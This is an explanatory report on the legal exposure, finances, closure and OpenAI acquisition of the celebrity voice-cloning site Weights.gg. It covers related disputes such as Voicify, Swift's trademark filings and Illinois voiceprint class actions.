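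The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reached the opposite result in 2021. Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia news anchor, had found her photograph in a dating ad on Facebook. Two of the three judges ruled that her publicity claim was about intellectual property, so Section 230 didn't block it.

San Francisco is in the Ninth Circuit, whose precedent would have favored the company. But if the founders had incorporated it in Delaware, as is usual for venture-backed start-ups, Swift could have sued it there. California's state courts also don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit on this question.

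Even the Ninth Circuit's reading protects a website only from claims over material that other people provide. Swift could argue that a model trained or a cover made on the company's computers is partly the company's own work. The company would answer that Beth chose the voice and Carlos chose the song, and that its software followed their instructions. The 1996 law was written before any service like this existed, and its wording doesn't settle the argument.

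Earlier versions of the NO FAKES Act treated the new federal right as intellectual property under Section 230, which would have ended the disagreement for voice clones.

### Voicify, the closest parallel

Record companies acted against a similar business, Voicify, a British site now called Jammable. Aditya Bansal, a computer science student at the University of Southampton, founded it in 2023. That May, he told the Financial Times that he had already made "a lot" of money. By October the site had more than a million visits a month, and subscriptions started at $7.99.

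In its October 2023 submission to the US Trade Representative, the RIAA described how the service Voicify worked. The user pasted a YouTube link and picked a voice. Voicify then ripped the video, extracted the vocal, changed it with a voice model, and gave the user copies of the new vocal, the instrumental and the finished mix. The RIAA considered these copies unauthorized and also said that the service infringed the singers' rights of publicity.

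The complaint was shrewdly framed, because one can object to a copied instrumental without having to decide whether a voice model is a copy. Most of the description would also have applied to Weights.gg, which made covers from songs in much the same way.

The RIAA wanted Voicify on the US government's yearly list of "notorious markets" for piracy. The list has no legal force, but it informs trade talks and embarrasses the companies on it. The government left Voicify off. Complete Music Update's *RIAA welcomes US government's latest piracy reports* (2024) reports that the RIAA welcomed the list anyway and asked officials to take "a close look" at voice clones in future.

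By the following October the RIAA had dropped voice-cloning sites from its submission. It mentioned clones only in its complaint about Krakenfiles, a file-storage site that it accused of hosting music for training voice models and finished covers. Complete Music Update's *“Bulletproof” ISPs in the spotlight as RIAA submits annual piracy gripes* (2024) suggests that the group may have decided the submission was the wrong place to argue about AI.

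The list covers foreign markets, so it was the wrong place to argue about Weights.gg. Record companies could sue Weights.gg, a San Francisco company, in an American court without a trade official's help, as they did with the AI music generators Suno and Udio. The site's absence from the list therefore doesn't mean that they approved of it or hadn't noticed it.

In late February 2024, lawyers for the BPI, the British record labels' trade group, wrote to Voicify, threatening legal action unless it stopped infringing copyright. Music Business Worldwide's *AI vocal cloning app Voicify offers 3,000 deepfake models* calls this the BPI's first legal action against a service for musical deepfakes. The Musicians' Union and several groups of songwriters, publishers and independent labels supported the action.

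Britain has no general right of publicity, so the BPI relied on copyright. Nick Eziefula, a lawyer at the British firm Simkins, told Music Business Worldwide that a voice might also be personal data, and that an artist might complain of false endorsement. He thought such a service could hardly exist without using the singers' recordings, which would be unlawful in England without permission or an exception. The site's terms made customers responsible for the output, but couldn't remove the company's responsibility for its own copying.

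After the letter, the site became Jammable and changed some of its functions. Its voices still included Adele, Prince and Amy Winehouse, and subscriptions cost from $1.99 to $89.99 a month. The AI-written OECD entry that mentions removed models doesn't say how many were removed. In October 2024, Complete Music Update still referred to the BPI's action only as a threat.

A year of pressure from two national trade groups had led to a new name, some other changes and fewer models, though how many fewer is unknown. If Weights received similar letters, its managers had reason to think the site could survive them.

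### Swift's trademark applications

Taylor Swift's company, TAS Rights Management, filed three trademark applications on April 24, 2026, about three weeks after Weights.gg went offline. Two are for recordings of Swift saying "Hey, it's Taylor Swift" and "Hey, it's Taylor", and the third is for an image of her on stage. In *Taylor Swift files new trademark applications*, written for the Associated Press, Sherman (2026) cites a legal expert who sees the filings as a defense against AI.

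A trademark identifies who is behind a product. If a scammer used a clone of Swift to open an ad with "Hey, it's Taylor", a registered trademark would give her a simple argument that the ad misled people. Carlos's "Jolene" doesn't contain either greeting, and a listener who sees the label "AI cover" knows that Swift didn't make it. The trademarks also wouldn't clearly cover Beth's model, which can produce the greetings but doesn't contain them.

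Bloomberg Government's *Taylor Swift’s ‘Bad Blood’ With AI Proves Sound Trademarks’ Rise* (2026) notes that Congress didn't design the 1946 trademark law for voice cloning, and predicts difficulties in registering sound trademarks and enforcing them. Swift already has an alternative to registration, since Waits won a false-endorsement claim under the same law without registering his voice. The court struck out the separate $100,000 award in his case because the other damages already covered the harm.

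The Associated Press reported in April that the applications were awaiting examination. Secure Your Trademark's undated post *Taylor Swift’s AI Voice And Image Trademark Filings* also describes them as pending.

### The Illinois voiceprint suits

Less famous people may have a better chance under a privacy law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, which Illinois passed in 2008. It covers fingerprints, face scans and voiceprints. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it, and get a signed release.

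In May 2026, Illinois journalists, podcasters, audiobook narrators and actors filed nine proposed class actions against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Their law firm, Loevy + Loevy, says in *Illinois Journalists, Actors, and Vocal Artists File Class-Action Lawsuits* that the companies collected voiceprints from published recordings, without notice or consent, to train AI. Independent musicians had already brought similar claims against Google, Suno and Udio's owner, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026).

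The act provides $1,000 per person for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so a class of 1,000 people could claim $1 million to $5 million. Class members don't have to be famous or prove lost income. In the case against Google, the plaintiffs also rely on Illinois's publicity and consumer protection laws, according to Baird Holm's *Evolving AI Claims* (2026).

The main dispute is over what a voiceprint is. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* says that a voiceprint, unlike an ordinary recording, involves analyzing features such as pitch and cadence to identify or distinguish a speaker. AI companies can argue that they were teaching software to talk, not to recognize anyone. The plaintiffs in Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) answer that a company selling voice clones is selling voiceprints: "The voiceprint is not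 a backstage input to those products."

In an earlier case, *Delgado v. Meta*, Meta argued that it had only recordings of a Facebook user and had never used them to identify her. Judge Susan Illston refused to decide the case in Meta's favor without a trial. The argument therefore doesn't automatically succeed, but the ruling doesn't establish that a voice model is a voiceprint.

In late July 2026, Google and Meta asked the courts to dismiss the new suits, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Google argues that the plaintiffs haven't identified which of their recordings it used or given facts showing that it extracted their voiceprints, according to Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?* There has been no reported ruling on either request.

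An Illinois radio host with a model on Weights.gg would have had an easier time on this point, because the host's name would have been on the page and the maker might have described the recordings, as the maker of the Liam Neeson model did. The company could still have argued that a file for producing a voice isn't a voiceprint, or that a user, not the company, had collected the recordings.

### Whether anyone sued Weights.gg

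There is no known lawsuit against Weights.gg over its voice models, but the evidence is limited. News accounts of the sale to OpenAI don't mention one. The omission matters most in Biometric Update's article, which lists the nine companies in the Illinois suits as examples of growing legal pressure. A case against Weights itself would have been an obvious example to include.

The company is also missing from ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Litigation v. AI companies* (2026), a map of cases as of May 28. The map is limited to one state's law, so it doesn't cover copyright or publicity claims elsewhere. Ruling out a lawsuit would require searching federal and state court records, including for Paulson Court Inc., the publisher of the phone app. Even that search wouldn't reveal a threatening letter or a private settlement.

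Closing the site didn't cancel existing claims. Copyright owners generally have three years to sue, so they could still sue over copying done in March 2026 as late as March 2029.

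## Why the site closed and what OpenAI bought

Weights raised roughly $4 million in venture capital, according to PitchBook, which collects data on private firms. The figure became public through the New York Times's report on the OpenAI deal. *OpenAI snaps up firm that makes tools to clone people's voice*, published by DT Next, a newspaper in Chennai, India, appears to be a reprint of that report. DT Next doesn't credit the Times, but its article includes nearly everything that other outlets attribute to the Times, so it is the fullest account of the sale.

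There are no published figures for the company's revenue, costs or number of subscribers. PitchBook's data on small start-ups can be incomplete, so the company may have raised more than $4 million.

### How long $4 million lasts

Suppose Weights had six employees from the start, no income and no expenses except staff. The costs per person below include payroll taxes and benefits, and are illustrative assumptions, not company figures.

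| Yearly cost per person | Yearly cost for six people | How long $4 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $900,000 | 4 years 5 months |
| $200,000 | $1.2 million | 3 years 4 months |
| $300,000 | $1.8 million | 2 years 3 months |

The site lasted about 31 months, from its earliest known model pages in September 2023 to the end of March 2026. At $200,000 a year per person, which is modest for San Francisco engineers, six people would cost $100,000 a month, or $3.1 million over that period. That leaves $900,000 for everything else, or about $29,000 a month.

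Replicate charges 12 cents for a typical RVC training run, so $29,000 pays for about 240,000 runs. Free users got one run a week, so about 56,000 people using their full allowance would have used up that money in a month. That would have left nothing for making covers, images and videos, which also need graphics cards.

The real budget was probably less tight in some ways. The team may have been smaller at first, and the company had some income from subscriptions and app purchases. It may also have paid less for computing than Replicate's customers do, since Replicate's prices include its profit.

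Subscriptions could in principle have covered the gap. The price of a Weights subscription isn't on record, but Voicify, its closest competitor, charged at least $7.99 a month in 2023. At that price, Weights would have needed about 12,500 subscribers to pay six people a total of $100,000 a month. If the site had the estimated 440,000 visitors in its busiest month, one in 35 would have had to subscribe. Weights would have needed more subscribers to cover computing and app store commissions.

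Free users could earn extra training runs by referring friends instead of paying. The main benefits of subscribing were unlimited training and faster processing. These appealed most to the people who trained the most models, so the customers most willing to pay were also the most expensive to serve.

### The closure notice

The most detailed account of the company's reasons for closing comes from AudioCleaner AI, a competitor. It published a list of ten alternatives to Weights.gg shortly before the site went offline and ranked itself first. The list includes a paraphrase of the company's announcement.

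According to this paraphrase, the platform had never been profitable. The team had tried several ways of making money, but none covered operating costs. Dealing with abuse and spam and keeping the site safe also took more resources than the company had. All services would go offline after March 31, and users would lose access to their content.

AudioCleaner AI wanted to win over the site's users, so it had a reason to make the closure sound final and urgent. But it had no obvious reason to invent the explanation, and its readers could have compared the paraphrase with the original at the time. The paraphrase might still omit something important. None of the news accounts of the sale to OpenAI repeats the company's reasons for closing, so AudioCleaner AI is the only source for them.

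The team was so small that its complaint about abuse and spam is easy to believe. Checking each of the library's 35,000 voice models for two minutes would have taken one employee about 1,170 hours, or 29 working weeks. That doesn't include the images, videos, comments and chat characters, or anything uploaded in the meantime.

The company had announced the closure by March 24, when someone started a Change.org petition, *Demand Weights.com create a backup app and website!*, which mentions the loss of service on March 31. Users therefore had at least a week's warning.

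The petition's author wasn't sure whether the announcement was serious, because the company had played pranks on users around April Fools' Day before. The petition also describes Weights as a fitness service for tracking workouts, perhaps because an AI wrote it and guessed from the name. It shows 21 supporters, out of a goal of 1,000.

The Decoder reports that Weights.gg's last day of service was March 31, 2026, and that the company said goodbye to its community on its website the next day.

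### What users lost and what they could keep

People who had worked only in a browser lost the most. Their voice models, covers, images and videos were on the company's servers, along with their chat characters and the characters' memories of earlier conversations. There is no record of whether the company provided a tool for exporting everything at once. Users could download voice models one at a time, as they always had, but this was tedious for someone with dozens of models and a week's notice, and impossible for anyone who missed the announcement.

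Replay users kept the voices they had already downloaded, but they could no longer get new ones from the company's library. Links to covers they had shared from Replay probably stopped working.

Some models also survived on Hugging Face, but those copies aren't permanent because their owners can delete them. In May 2024, *Delete weights* (Raaawww, 2024) asked the owner of a popular collection of RVC voices to delete its models, without giving a reason. That collection was a duplicate of another user's, which shows why it is hard to remove a voice model completely.

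A user could also save a voice without saving the model. Zero-shot voice-cloning systems need only a short clip, so someone could have generated a few sentences with the old model and uploaded the recording to another service. Fish Audio's *YouAnimate (Weights.gg)* lists several voices with "Weights.gg" in their names, including Peppy Pom Poms and Bea Spells-A-Lot. These voices run on Fish Audio's own system, so whoever added them probably uploaded audio rather than RVC files.

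Users also lost the shared catalog, including its likes, comments and makers' notes on what each voice was good at. Copying the model files wouldn't preserve any of this. Hobbyists had a similar loss in October 2023, when AI Hub disappeared and some of them moved to Weights.gg.

### The sale

On May 15, 2026, six weeks after the site went offline, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had bought the company earlier in the year. It cited two people familiar with the deal, who spoke anonymously because they weren't authorized to discuss it publicly. According to DT Next's text, these two people provided the main facts:

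- OpenAI bought the company's intellectual property and took on its small team.
- The employees no longer work as a group and have joined teams in different parts of OpenAI.
- OpenAI is unlikely to release a product similar to Weights.gg.

The Times couldn't learn the terms of the deal and didn't know what OpenAI planned to do with the technology. DT Next's text includes no comment from OpenAI or Weights.

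DT Next lists Taylor Swift, Kanye West and members of Blackpink among the top voice models in the library. It mentions Samuel L. Jackson's voice only in a separate sentence about a YouTube user who cloned it with the company's technology, though several summaries put him in the same list. The site may have had a public model of Jackson's voice, but the Times's report doesn't establish that.

"Intellectual property" could mean several things here. The company presumably owned the code for its website and for Replay, its trademarks and its domain names. It didn't own RVC, which OpenAI or anyone else could already use for free. Users made most of the voice models from other people's recordings, and the company may have had only permission to host them. It is also unknown whether OpenAI received the models, the recordings that people uploaded for training, or users' account details.

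OpenAI sometimes publicizes its purchases. It announced its acquisition of TBPN, a daily technology talk show, on its own website with a statement from one of the hosts, though it had an obvious reason to publicize a media company with an audience. A much larger purchase, of a camera start-up, became public through the Wall Street Journal, according to *OpenAI buys camera startup Glass Imaging for over $300m* (Constantin, 2026). The silence about Weights is therefore weak evidence of embarrassment, since six people joining a very large company is minor news.

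No later statement from OpenAI about the deal has come to light, nor has any securities filing that mentions it. At the time of the Times's report, OpenAI hoped to list its shares by the end of 2026. Companies going public have to describe important acquisitions, but this one was probably too small to require it. Even if OpenAI had paid ten times what investors put into Weights, the price would have been $40 million, less than a seventh of what it reportedly paid for Glass Imaging.

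### Whether OpenAI bought the company before it closed

Published accounts disagree on whether the site closed before or after the sale to OpenAI, and none cites a document or a person as its source for the order. If the sale came first, OpenAI may have caused the closure; otherwise, it bought what was left of a company that had already given up on its product.

IT Voice's *OpenAI Quietly Acquires Voice Cloning Startup Weights.gg to Boost Audio AI Capabilities* reports that the website and Replay ceased operations after the acquisition. Hoodline's *SF’s OpenAI Snaps Up Voice‑Clone Upstart, Erases Star‑Studded Library Overnight* (2026) claims that OpenAI itself took the service and its catalog offline. Hoodline, a local news site, labels the article as AI-assisted. The article cites The Information, a technology news outlet, for the purchase of the staff and technology but gives no source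 for the claim that OpenAI shut the site down. Its headline is also wrong to say "overnight", since users had at least a week's notice.

Other coverage places the deal weeks after the closure, again without evidence. Biometric Update correctly reports that news of the acquisition came after the March announcement, but this is easy to misread as meaning that the deal itself came later.

DT Next, whose text is the closest to the original reporting, says that OpenAI bought the company "this year" and that the company announced its closure in March, but it doesn't say which happened first. PYMNTS, summarizing the Times, also dates the sale only to "earlier this year". The sale therefore took place between January 1 and May 15.

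By May 15 the employees had moved to different teams, so OpenAI probably didn't hire them in the final days of that period. But six weeks is enough time to hire six people and assign them to teams, so the sale could still have followed the closure.

The company's stated reasons also don't show whether the team agreed to join OpenAI before or after announcing the closure. The team might have run out of money, announced the closure and then looked for jobs. It might also have given the same explanation after already agreeing to join OpenAI, because the losses could be why it agreed, and buyers often ask sellers to keep a deal confidential.

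Both versions could be partly right if the two companies agreed on the deal before the announcement and completed it after the site went offline.

### OpenAI's own voice cloning

OpenAI already had a voice-cloning system, Voice Engine, when Weights.gg was a few weeks old. The software developer Simon Willison (2024), quoting OpenAI's explanation of the system, reports that the company previewed it on September 25, 2023, as the technology behind the spoken voices in ChatGPT's mobile apps. That November, OpenAI began selling developers a service that reads text aloud in six preset voices. Professional actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each voice.

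The public was using Voice Engine months before OpenAI presented it as a cloning tool in March 2024, but OpenAI let only a small group of partners use it to clone any voice from a sample. Doctors at one partner, a health system in Rhode Island, recreated the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumor. Their sample came from a video she had made for a school project.

When OpenAI announced the preview, it barred these partners from impersonating a person or organization without consent or a legal right, and from building services that let individual users create their own voices. Partners also needed the original speaker's explicit and informed consent, and had to tell listeners that the voices were AI-generated. OpenAI added a watermark so that it could trace recordings back to Voice Engine.

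It also suggested that banks stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity, and that any wider release of such technology include a "no-go voice list" to block clones that sound too much like prominent people.

Weights.gg routinely broke almost all of these rules. Anyone could create a voice there, with just a YouTube link as the source of recordings, and the main attraction was the voices of prominent people. OpenAI couldn't have kept the site running without abandoning its own policy or removing most of what people came for, so the two sources' claim that it won't release a similar product is easy to believe. DT Next also found no sign that OpenAI planned to offer voice cloning beyond its limited set of partners.

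OpenAI had its own dispute over a celebrity's voice in May 2024, when Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI assistant in the film *Her*, complained that a ChatGPT voice called Sky sounded like her. She said she had earlier turned down a request from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to voice ChatGPT. OpenAI said Sky was another actress using her natural voice, but withdrew the voice anyway. Fortune (2024) reports that some people wondered why OpenAI had to remove it if that was true. One possible reason is Bette Midler's case over the Ford commercial, in which the jury found against the advertising agency even though the singer was someone else.

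Since then, OpenAI has focused on voices for conversation. In the same month as the Times's report, it published information for developers on using its voice technology in their apps, for instance to translate speech as someone talks. It had also let drivers talk to ChatGPT by bringing it to CarPlay, Apple's system for using a phone through a car's dashboard.

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Live-1, calling it its "smartest voice model yet" (Wright, 2026, *The Future Is Always Listening*). Most earlier voice assistants waited for the user to finish before answering. GPT-Live-1 can listen and speak at the same time, so it can cope when someone interrupts it or pauses to think. By September 15, OpenAI had opened it to developers, who can use it for tasks such as customer service and sales (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-Live-1 Lets AI Listen and Speak at the Same Time*).

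Nothing connects the Weights team to any of these products. Timing is the main difficulty in a live conversation, whereas an RVC cover copies its timing from an existing performance. GPT-Live-1 also came out less than two months after the Times reported that the team had scattered, so the team probably arrived after much of the work on it was done.

### Failure as a business

This explanation has the most direct support because it is the only one traceable to the company, though only through a competitor's paraphrase. It also fits what the company did. Weights gave away expensive computing and tried subscriptions, app purchases and referrals. It expanded from voices into images, videos and chat characters, as a company might if its original product wasn't making enough money. Meanwhile, free zero-shot systems were making a library of trained voices less valuable.

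But many start-ups lose money for years and survive because investors keep funding them. "Never profitable" explains why Weights needed more money, but not why it stopped in March 2026. Most likely, it was running out of money and couldn't raise more or didn't want to. The timing roughly fits, since staff costs alone would have used up $4 million in two to four and a half years on the assumptions in the table above.

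The sale price would help show why the site closed. If OpenAI paid little more than the cost of hiring six people, the business had probably failed and investors had probably lost most of their money. A price of $30 million would suggest that the company had something valuable to sell and that losses weren't the only reason the site closed.

### Legal risk

AI Directory attributes the closure to legal and copyright risk and the difficulty of moderating uploads, but its evidence is thin. It mentions a YouTube video, "End Of An Era: Goodbye, Weights.gg", without identifying who made it, and otherwise refers vaguely to information shared publicly. It also gets the site's launch date wrong.

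A site can get into serious trouble without anyone suing it. Civitai, a website where people share models for generating images, lost its credit card processor in May 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Users could no longer pay by card for new memberships or for "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images. A similar decision by a payment company could have cut off most of Weights.gg's income within days.

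Civitai also banned models designed to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. Civitai was still useful after the ban because people also went there for art styles and invented characters. Weights.gg would have had more trouble surviving such a ban, since famous singers' voices were much of the reason people visited.

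The comparison has limits. Civitai's critics were mainly concerned about nonconsensual pornography, which alarms payment companies and legislators far more than a fake Kanye West cover does. There is also no evidence that Weights lost its payment processor or received a legal threat.

Similar businesses also kept going. Jammable was still on AudioCleaner AI's list of alternatives in 2026, two years after the British record industry threatened it. AudioCleaner AI advertised the voices of Taylor Swift, Kendrick Lamar, BTS and SpongeBob to people leaving Weights.gg. A competitor would have been unlikely to advertise those names if legal pressure had made the business impossible.

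Legal risk could still have contributed indirectly. Investors might have refused to put more money into a company that record labels could sue, and the cost of what AudioCleaner AI called "ensuring a safe environment" would have included handling complaints from people whose voices were on the site. The company could then truthfully blame its finances without mentioning the law.

The reports don't make clear whether OpenAI bought the company's shares or bought its code and hired its staff separately. If it bought the shares, it would have taken on any claims against the company. If it bought only the code and hired the staff, most claims would normally have stayed with the old company. The sale therefore doesn't show that OpenAI considered the risk small.

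### Hiring the staff

*Weekly Updates* (livetok, 2026), a voice-industry newsletter, calls the Weights deal an "acquihire", meaning the purchase of a small start-up mainly to hire its employees. The newsletter includes no reporting of its own, but the term fits the facts, since OpenAI took on the whole team, split it up and apparently had no plans for the product.

OpenAI's purchase of the intellectual property is consistent with this. An employer that hires an entire engineering team usually wants the rights to their old code too, so that nobody can later accuse the engineers of taking it without permission.

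OpenAI also had little need for the technology. Its Voice Engine could copy a voice from 15 seconds of audio, and the core software Weights ran was free. Singing may be an exception, because OpenAI designed Voice Engine to read text aloud, while Weights had years of experience with converted vocals. But if OpenAI had wanted to build a singing product, it would probably have kept at least some of the team together. Hoodline reported that the staff joined OpenAI's voice work, but the Times's two sources, who were in a better position to know, said they were spread across the company.

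The employees' other experience may have been more valuable. Six people had run a website with millions of visits a month, a desktop program and a phone app. They had also kept graphics cards in steady use while serving a large audience on a small budget. OpenAI has many uses for those skills, most of them unrelated to voices.

OpenAI's wish to hire the team explains why it bought the company, but it explains the closure only if the sale came first. In that case, OpenAI would have had no reason to leave its six new employees running a site for cloning celebrity voices.

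### Removing an embarrassing library

One commentator has inferred that OpenAI wanted the library gone before it went public. No source with knowledge of the deal has said so. The inference draws on OpenAI's other activities at the time, some of which DT Next describes. OpenAI was preparing for a stock-market listing and concentrating on products that make money. It had also hired Charles Porch, who managed Instagram's relationships with celebrities, to improve its own relationship with Hollywood.

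OpenAI was also closing Sora, an app for sharing AI-generated videos. Sora had gone viral the previous fall and alarmed Hollywood, partly because people used it to make videos of copyrighted characters without permission. OpenAI announced the end of the app on March 24, 2026, according to AP (2026). This was the same day as the Weights petition and a week before Weights.gg's last day, so someone might connect the two closures.

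But Sora was OpenAI's own product, while OpenAI had no connection to Weights.gg's library of Taylor Swift imitations until it bought the company. The purchase led to headlines in May about OpenAI acquiring a company famous for imitating celebrities. OpenAI could have avoided that embarrassment most simply by not buying it.

Taking the site down would also have achieved little, because copies of many of the models were already on Hugging Face and on users' computers, and anyone who wanted a famous voice could go to Jammable or Fish Audio. If Weights decided to close for lack of money before OpenAI became involved, the library was going offline anyway, at no cost to OpenAI.

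OpenAI may have wanted the employees and made closing the site a condition of the purchase, because it couldn't own a public library of celebrity clones while courting Hollywood and investors. This is more plausible than OpenAI buying the company in order to close the site, but it requires the two companies to have reached an agreement before the announcement in March. The evidence neither confirms nor rules that out.
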